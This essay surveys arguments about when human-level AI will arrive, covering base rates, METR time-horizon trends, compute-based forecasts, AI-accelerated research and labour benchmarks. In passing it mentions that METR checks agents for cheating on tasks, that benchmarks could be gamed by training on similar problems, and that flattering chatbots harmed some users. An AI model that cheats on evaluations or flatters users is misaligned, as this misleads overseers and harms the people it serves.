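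From 1956 to 2026 is 70 years, so the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. (*Limitations of Laplace's Rule of Succession* works the same example after 66 years and gets 1/68.) For the next ten years, multiply the chances of failing in each:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Almost all the terms cancel, which leaves a 10/81 chance of success, or about 12%. By the same rule, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 71 years, by 2097.

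Read this way, the dismissal is a forecast that people can score. It is also less dismissive than it sounds, because someone who calls AGI a fantasy presumably means that the chance of it arriving within a decade is well below one in eight.

### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule starts with estimates for AGI that are far too high. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. The unit hardly matters now, since for the ten years from 2026, months give 12.5% and years give 12.3%. Very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and if a rule's estimates start far too high, they are likely to stay too high after it takes the failures into account.

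Davidson wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and whether AGI has arrived. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money. A prior is a probability that someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence, and Davidson calls his semi-informative because it draws on a little knowledge of how hard such projects tend to be. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

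1/(F + n/v)

Here 1/F is the chance of success on the first trial. The number v, which Davidson usually sets at 1, controls how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule is the special case where F is 2 and v is 1.

Davidson's central choice for F is 300, with a preferred range from 100 to 1,000. He chose it by looking at four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes:

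| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one, and at least 1/3000 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
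| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The estimates for ambitious technologies draw on 11 successes that took a median of 75 years. The limit of 1/100 is a sanity check. If researchers are attempting about ten transformative technologies at once, a higher figure would imply more breakthroughs per decade than Davidson thinks credible.

With F set to 300 and 64 years without AGI, the model gave about a 4% chance of AGI arriving between 2020 and 2036. For the ten years from 2026, the same formula gives about 2.6%, roughly a fifth of Laplace's figure.

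The formula also shows how strong the long wait is as evidence. Seventy failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72 if F is 2, but only from 1/1000 to 1/1070 if F is 1,000. Seventy years of failure are therefore a strong reason to reject a very high estimate but a weak reason to adopt a very low one. If v is 1 and the count starts in 1956, no value of F gives more than about a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years. But to get down to 1%, a person must have believed before anyone had tried that AGI would probably take about nine hundred years. That belief may be defensible, but it needs an argument that doesn't rest on the failures since 1956.

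### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tries counting each 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done as one trial. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs, and researchers may learn as much from a tenfold increase in a small total as in a large one. He takes this total to grow 4.3% a year in a typical research field and 11% in AI. At AI's pace, the 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 years of typical growth, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With F still at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/499, or about 8%, double the calendar figure.

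Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system as a trial. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computing fell by a factor of about a hundred billion, while spending on a single system rose to around $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Trials defined this way come quickly, which helps raise the central estimate to 15%. The estimate also rises because Davidson gives half the weight to versions that start counting only once a system's training used about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. Few trials had failed since then, so past failures lower the probability less in those versions.

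| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These figures are chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020. Combining the methods, Davidson settled on 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He calculated that the 8% should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

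The computing estimates depend on how much developers spend. Davidson averaged an estimate of 11%, which assumes that the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, with one of 20%, which assumes that it costs $100 billion. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so developers passed the lower figure more than a decade early. The early spending raises the forecast less than one might expect, because the extra trials already run without producing AGI count as failures.

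The model can also account for the strongest form of "just a computer", the belief that no program could ever do the work. Even giving that belief a 20% weight in 1956 lowers the calendar-year estimate for 2036 by only about a quarter, from 4.2% to 3.2%. The weight rises to 23% by 2020 because the failure to build AGI is slightly better evidence that it is impossible than that it is merely difficult.

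### What a base rate leaves out

Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and no formula settles which class to use. This is the reference-class problem. AGI is a goal of a well-funded research field, but it is also an old dream, and Davidson's reviewers suggested comparing it with immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Davidson replies that he would give alchemy a lower first-trial chance and a higher chance of being impossible, partly because human beings already show that general intelligence can exist. That is reasonable, but views about AGI then help to choose the class that was supposed to inform them. He calls all his reference-class arguments fairly weak. Raising the first-year chance from 1/3000 to 1/50, the widest range he thinks anyone could easily justify, raises the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 0.5% to 12%. Anyone choosing a first-year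 chance today also knows already that AGI did not come quickly, and so may count the same failures twice.

The forecast also depends on the starting date. Under Laplace's rule, someone who starts the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gets 27% for the ten years from 2026. Someone who starts in 1800 gets about 4%. Davidson considers dates as early as 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. With a first-year chance of 1/100, that start cuts the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a recent one. When Davidson weights the years by measures such as economic growth, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast rises to between 4% and 5%.

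Critics also reject the assumption of trials with a fixed chance of success. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an explainer of Davidson's report, calls the method useless and argues that AGI research had no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years the yearly chances of AGI in these models were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results are close because the models include no information about how many steps are left, so only one might remain.

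Knowing which problems remain unsolved greatly changes the estimate. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. If AGI needed three separate breakthroughs, each unsolved since 1956 and none making the others easier, the chance would drop to 0.8%. Breakthroughs are seldom this independent, since one new method often solves several problems. Still, a sceptic who could name three missing abilities and show that progress on one doesn't help with the others would have a much stronger case than the base rate provides.

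That would be direct evidence about AI systems, which Davidson deliberately excludes. His imaginary recluse doesn't know that today's systems fall short of AGI, which would lower the estimate for the next few years, or how fast they are improving, which might raise it. He concedes that a base rate is not worth working out when better evidence is available, such as an announcement from Apple of the next iPhone's release date.

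Forecasts that use direct evidence now give much earlier dates than Laplace's 2097. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models of computing trends put their central estimates in the 2030s. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. They also warn that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration, so there is not yet much reason to trust the earlier dates either.

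A forecaster can combine both kinds of evidence by taking the starting odds from the base rate and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio for what the systems do. Laplace's 12% is odds of 10 to 71. If the abilities of current systems are three times as probable in a world where AGI arrives within ten years as in one where it doesn't, the forecast rises to about 30%. If they are a third as probable, it falls to about 4.5%. Both ratios are invented, and forecasters disagree about the real ratio. But anyone who stops at the base rate has in effect set it at 1, which treats seventy years of results from AI research as no more informative than the fact that the machines are computers.

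## Arguments that human-level AI is near

People who expect AGI within about ten years rely mostly on evidence that a base rate leaves out. They point to the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, the computing power that goes into them, and the help that AI already gives its developers. Each argument projects a measured trend into the future, and it can fail if the trend stops or if the quantity measured is a poor guide to general ability.

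### The length of the tasks AI can finish

The best-known evidence is a graph from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople pass it around on social media, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. Their argument, in full, is:

1. The length of the software tasks that AI can finish has grown exponentially since 2019.
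2. It will keep growing at a similar rate for several more years.
3. An AI that could finish software projects lasting months could do most other cognitive work too.
4. Therefore AGI is probably only a few years away.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement behind premise 1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools and left to work alone, six times on each task, and checks whether the agent cheated. Finally it fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

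P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 80%. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

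The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
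| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

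If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI would have an even chance of finishing a year-long software project by the summer of 2028. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long as a 40-hour working week, so the horizon has to double about 5.6 times to go from a week to a year, which takes about 20 months.

### How far to trust the trend

That date depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes when measuring the trend. METR's January figures give three doubling times:

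| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Year-long tasks reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | End of 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | End of 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | Spring 2028 |

A short window picks up a real change of pace sooner, but it is noisier because it contains fewer models. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR revised its task collection in January, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace is temporary. Since 2024, developers have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Once this takes up a large share of their computing budgets, it can't keep growing faster than the budgets do. The essay therefore predicted that slower growth would return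 in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is about 110 days, so most of the slowdown has yet to appear.

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* objects that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks were in that range. Because the topics of these tasks were public, a company could train its models on similar problems, even by accident. A reply to the essay points out that the exponential trend is also based on six years of earlier models and on other sets of tasks.

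In November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

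The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range after GPT-4, so some of the rapid growth in their time horizons in those years results from measuring progress by task length. This doesn't explain the growth since 2025, because difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond half an hour.

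Some readers of the graph object that succeeding half the time is not good enough. METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. The 80% horizon passed three hours in April 2026. But METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Its graph therefore gives only indirect evidence about work in which a single mistake is serious.

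The most serious objection is to premise 3. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and its professionals start without background knowledge, like new hires. Most jobs depend on colleagues, on unwritten knowledge and on results that no program can score. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Its November update included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

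Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. He extrapolates METR's graph to get an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap is 33-fold. Naam responds to objections that his extrapolation used a poor index of ability, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's, and that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible.

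Even a 133-fold gap would delay the forecast by just over two years at the current pace, because it amounts to about seven doublings. But this calculation assumes that success on messy work grows as fast as success on tidy work. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, at very different levels. Naam, however, finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than in the extrapolations. Four months is too short to settle the matter. If this difference in growth lasts for another year or two, premise 3 fails, however far the horizon for tidy software tasks has risen by then. Premise 2 would fail if that horizon stopped growing.

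### Four reasons for the trend to continue

A trend is safer to extend when its causes are known and likely to persist. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 because four drivers of progress would all keep working through 2028:

- pretraining, which is next-token training with more data and computing power
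- reinforcement learning
- test-time compute, which means letting a model reason for longer before it answers
- agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the argument in October 2026 and concluded that all four had held so far. He was especially pleased to have predicted that agents would be the next stage of scaling. His estimates of what the trend would bring by the end of 2026 were mostly too low, partly because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and he often assumed a pace halfway between that and the earlier one.

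Some independent evidence supports his verdict. Models have continued to improve roughly as expected with more training, and horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers introduced test-time compute. But most of the evidence measures overall progress, which might have looked much the same if pretraining had weakened while reinforcement learning took over. It therefore supports the claim that the drivers still work in combination better than the claim that each still works separately. Todd's claim also covers the whole of 2028, so it can't be fully tested for about two more years. His conclusion could still hold if one driver ran out and the others made up for it, but not if several stalled together, which could happen because they all depend on the supply of computing power.

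### Computing power compared with brains

An older argument rests on estimating how much computation a brain performs and projecting, from how fast computers are improving, when machines will catch up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated the computation in the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system, and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10 trillion operations a second. Based on the past growth of computing, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and strong AI to arrive, by about 2010.

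Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2008, but AGI did not follow. Moravec was right about the hardware, so the mistake must have been to assume that a computer as powerful as a brain would soon be as capable as one. Nobody in 2010 knew what program to run on such hardware, or how to train one.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, written at Open Philanthropy, improved on this by estimating how much computation it would take to *train* a human-level system. She made several estimates based on biology. For one, she started from the brain's computing power and estimated how much training a network of that size would need, which depends on whether the network gets feedback on its actions after seconds or after years. The highest estimate, about 10⁴⁵ operations, was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution.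 She combined the estimates into a weighted average because nobody knew which was right.

She then forecast how much computation developers would be able to use. This depends on their spending, on the price of computing, and on algorithmic progress, which is the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Multiplying the yearly growth in each gives the growth in "effective" computing, g. If training needs R operations and the largest run so far used C, then

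years to wait = log(R/C) / log(g)

GPT-3 used about 10²³ operations. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the distance to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, which makes R about 10³⁵. He reports that Cotra, and Davidson in a later version of her model, expected effective computing to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while data from Epoch AI put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. The formula shows how much this matters:

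| Yearly growth from 2020 | Years to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as expected | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only algorithmic progress | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, correcting everything | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's full model let the growth rates change over time and gave weight to very different values of R, so its central date was later, in the 2050s. But most of its error came from the same parameter, which Cotra had written was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers could not work directly on a system that nobody had built. Later studies found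 that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems than on old, easy ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how well people understand intelligence, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of understanding. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first, he said, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the date unreliable. He also denied that the brain is a good guide to how much computing power a machine requires. A neuron can fire only a few hundred times a second, while a chip can perform billions of steps in sequence in that time, so the most efficient way to do a task on one may be very inefficient on the other. He expected some new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant before the 2050s.

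Alexander answers that no such method has appeared. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. Alexander grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, since AGI could come early either because current methods worked quickly or because people found new ones. Yudkowsky's warning has more support than Alexander suggests here, because Cotra's largest error was in estimating how fast people learn to build AI, a rate Yudkowsky had said nobody could extrapolate.

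One weakness in Alexander's defence is that he counts agreement with current opinion in the model's favour, though its forecast has not yet resolved. With corrected numbers, the model gives a date of about 2030, which matches what people now expect. Nobody has trained an AGI, so R is as uncertain as it was in 2020. If R were 10⁴⁵, even 10.7-fold growth would not reach it until about 2041.

The model also gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities instead of ranges.

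The argument would fail if growth in effective computing slowed sharply or stopped producing more capable systems. The 10.7-fold yearly growth includes a 3.6-fold yearly increase in actual computation, which would multiply computation by more than 300,000 over ten years. A forecaster who doubts that developers can afford that increase should give a later date, even if Cotra's estimates of R are right.

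### AI that speeds up AI research

The trends so far have depended mostly on human researchers. If AI takes over much of their work, progress could speed up, and the better systems that result could speed it up again. Alexander reports that when Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. The argument holds only if AI can do a large share of research, this speeds up the whole process, and the gains more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

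On the first of these, Naam estimates from OpenAI's data about its own research that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes. Faisal reports that OpenAI also acknowledges METR's finding that models fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

Even if agents improve quickly, the work they can't do limits how much they speed up research. Suppose agents completed half of a researcher's work and took no time to run or check. The researcher would be twice as fast. A tenfold speedup would require agents to do 90% of the work. The real gain would be smaller in both cases, because someone has to check which attempts failed.

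METR tried to measure the help directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is a 1.8-fold gain over the older model, on a single pilot task where success is easy to measure.

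The evidence is harder to interpret for a whole company. METR also studied Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

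Research also takes judgement about which questions are worth pursuing, and the evidence for this is less favourable. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR's November update included tasks of this kind because they matter for automating AI research. Models designed the evaluations that METR's staff rejected, and they also had to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

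A model can speed up a researcher who has a clear goal, as in METR's pilot, but still be poor at deciding what the goal should be. Scoring arguments and designing evaluations are only a small part of research, and other tasks or later models may give a different result. The evidence suggests that AI can already make researchers more productive but can't yet replace the people who decide what to work on.

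AI doesn't have to do all the research for a feedback loop to occur, but the speed-up has to keep growing. If agents complete far more research tasks over the next few years and models still don't improve any faster, something else must be holding progress back, such as limited computing power for experiments or a shortage of good ideas. Repeated failures to find useful new training methods would suggest a shortage of ideas. If models began to invent methods that developers adopted, the trends above would probably underestimate the pace of progress.

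## Arguments that human-level AI is far off or will matter slowly

The better sceptical arguments are based on something current systems do badly, or something that slows the use of any new technology, rather than on AI being a computer. Some imply that AGI is decades away. Others would hold even if a company released AGI next year, because they concern how long the rest of the economy would take to make use of it.

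### Learning from little experience

In 2019 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice. Even on that generous estimate, a human professional learns the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did.

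Some sceptics conclude from comparisons like this that a system can have many skills without general intelligence, which they take to be the ability to learn quickly. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly defined intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He pointed out that developers can achieve high performance at one task with enough training data, so the performance doesn't show how the system would cope with a different task. The sceptics add that real work keeps changing, and that many skills leave few records to train on. Psychotherapy sessions and most business negotiations, for example, are private. More computing power can't supply the missing data, so the sceptics expect AGI to be far off, and at least one of them puts the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%.

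Chollet's definition may be a good one, but most AGI forecasts concern what a system can do, regardless of how it learned. A system that had learned every desk job inefficiently would still count as AGI in those forecasts. Inefficient learning delays AGI only if it leaves systems unable to do some of the work.

Language models need far more text than people do to learn. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while developers train large language models on trillions of tokens. But a model learns law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages from that text, a wider range than one person usually learns. A company can also train a model once and run many copies of it, whereas every new accountant must be trained from the beginning. And a trained model can pick up an unfamiliar format or rule from a few examples in its instructions, though this kind of fast learning is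 limited.

Sceptics also doubted that developers could scale up training much further. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that repeating the expansion of reinforcement learning that developers had achieved by late 2025 would take a million new data centres and about five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain. Models improved a great deal over the following year, although nobody built anything on that scale. Either training became more efficient or the gains came from somewhere else, so the calculation was a poor guide to how much further models could improve.

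A harder problem is that models don't keep learning on the job. Developers fix a model's internal numbers when training ends, so the model loses what it works out in one session unless somebody saves it as text. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, a method that would never teach anyone to play. An employee is often much more useful after six months than in the first week, and most of the difference comes from small corrections that nobody writes down.

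The usual workaround is to let the model keep notes, and newer models are better at using them. Anthropic had its models play Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck over many rounds. Letting them save notes in files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved an earlier model's, Opus 4.8. But a game is much shorter than a job, and notes can hold only what the model manages to put into words.

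There is some evidence that models depend heavily on what people have put into words. Turing Post describes ASI-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of 60 research projects in eleven sciences, which gives models different amounts of help. Scores fell sharply when the testers removed the written procedure, but removing the remaining hints made little further difference. Turing Post connects this to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. People also do worse without instructions, so the result supports the sceptics only to the extent that models' scores fall more than a trained scientist's would.

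Other versions of the argument have already failed. In late 2025 some sceptics wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any science. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its new models had solved two open problems in black hole physics. The same sceptics thought AI was far from seeing well enough for general use. Claude Fable 5 has since finished Pokémon FireRed using only raw screen images, without the maps and navigation aids that earlier Claude models needed.

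The remaining claim is about adapting over months. A company could test this by giving an agent a job for three months and comparing its improvement with a new employee's. If agents improved as much by keeping notes, the lack of continual learning would no longer be a reason to expect AGI to arrive late. It would be a strong reason if agents were still making their first-week mistakes in the twelfth week, even if they did well on short tasks.

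### Finished projects and whole jobs

Many tests of AI use questions or exercises written for the test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, for an average of $41 each. The index has 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The professionals had spent a median of 11.5 hours on a project and a mean of 28.9, since a few projects took more than 100. The median project price was $200 and the mean was $633.

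An AI agent receives the client's brief and its accompanying files, and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The later scores below come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

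| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported in mid-June 2026 that the best score had "barely moved" since the launch. That was accurate, but the best score more than tripled within a month.

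Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the summer they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. But better conditions can't explain most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers extended the time limit and added software. In the July round, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% under much the same conditions as Fable 5, except that Fable 5 had a larger budget because it costs more to run.

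In about 400 evaluations of the early agents, 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed between views. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many such failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking, listening or operating a complicated program. In a later round, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

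AI judges have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center explains that a judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which is what agents do worst. Until that changes, companies that use AI for this kind of work will need people to check the results.

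Agents did about as well on projects that had taken a professional a long time as on short ones. They could finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, so forecasters can't use them to predict when remote work in general will be automated. Sceptics who stress missing data would expect some unevenness like this, but their explanation fits music poorly, because recordings and scores are plentiful.

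Even a score of 100% would not show that AI can do a freelancer's whole job. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), working in a team (such as project management) or waiting for results (such as improving a website's search ranking). Brand and Burnham add that the agent gets one complete brief and delivers once, whereas real clients change their minds and explain themselves badly. They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers now do.

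This objection identifies what the index doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that AI will be bad at it. Chatbots already often ask people what they want. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to automate all current remote work, and not merely fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they appeared. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. Whether AI can do such jobs depends on whether it can handle the parts that nobody writes in a brief, such as noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing. Those parts also require unwritten knowledge that workers pick up over months, so AI's lack of continual learning may matter more for jobs than for projects.

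### How a new technology spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they put AI in the same class as electricity, the car and the internet, each of which changed most of the economy. They argue that such changes take decades, because a new method has no effect until somebody turns it into a useful product and other people reorganise their work around it.

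The essay separates these steps. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use software as an example:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies build products with them | A code editor with built-in AI |
| Early adoption | Individuals begin to use the products | People make simple apps for themselves |
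| Adaptation | Organisations and habits change | Software tailored to each user |

Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and the technology spreads only when many law firms adopt the tool. A better model may arrive every few months, but a firm still needs just as long to settle who is liable for a mistake, retrain its staff and stop billing by the hour.

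Electricity is the standard precedent for a technology whose effects came slowly. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and arranged the machines in the order of the work. A forecaster would have underrated electricity by judging it on factory output in 1900, or expected the gains much too early by judging it on the quality of the motors.

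Narayanan and Kapoor develop the argument in their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which argues that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have usually had unpredictable social effects. These effects come from how people and the technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. The harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had thought imminent did not happen.

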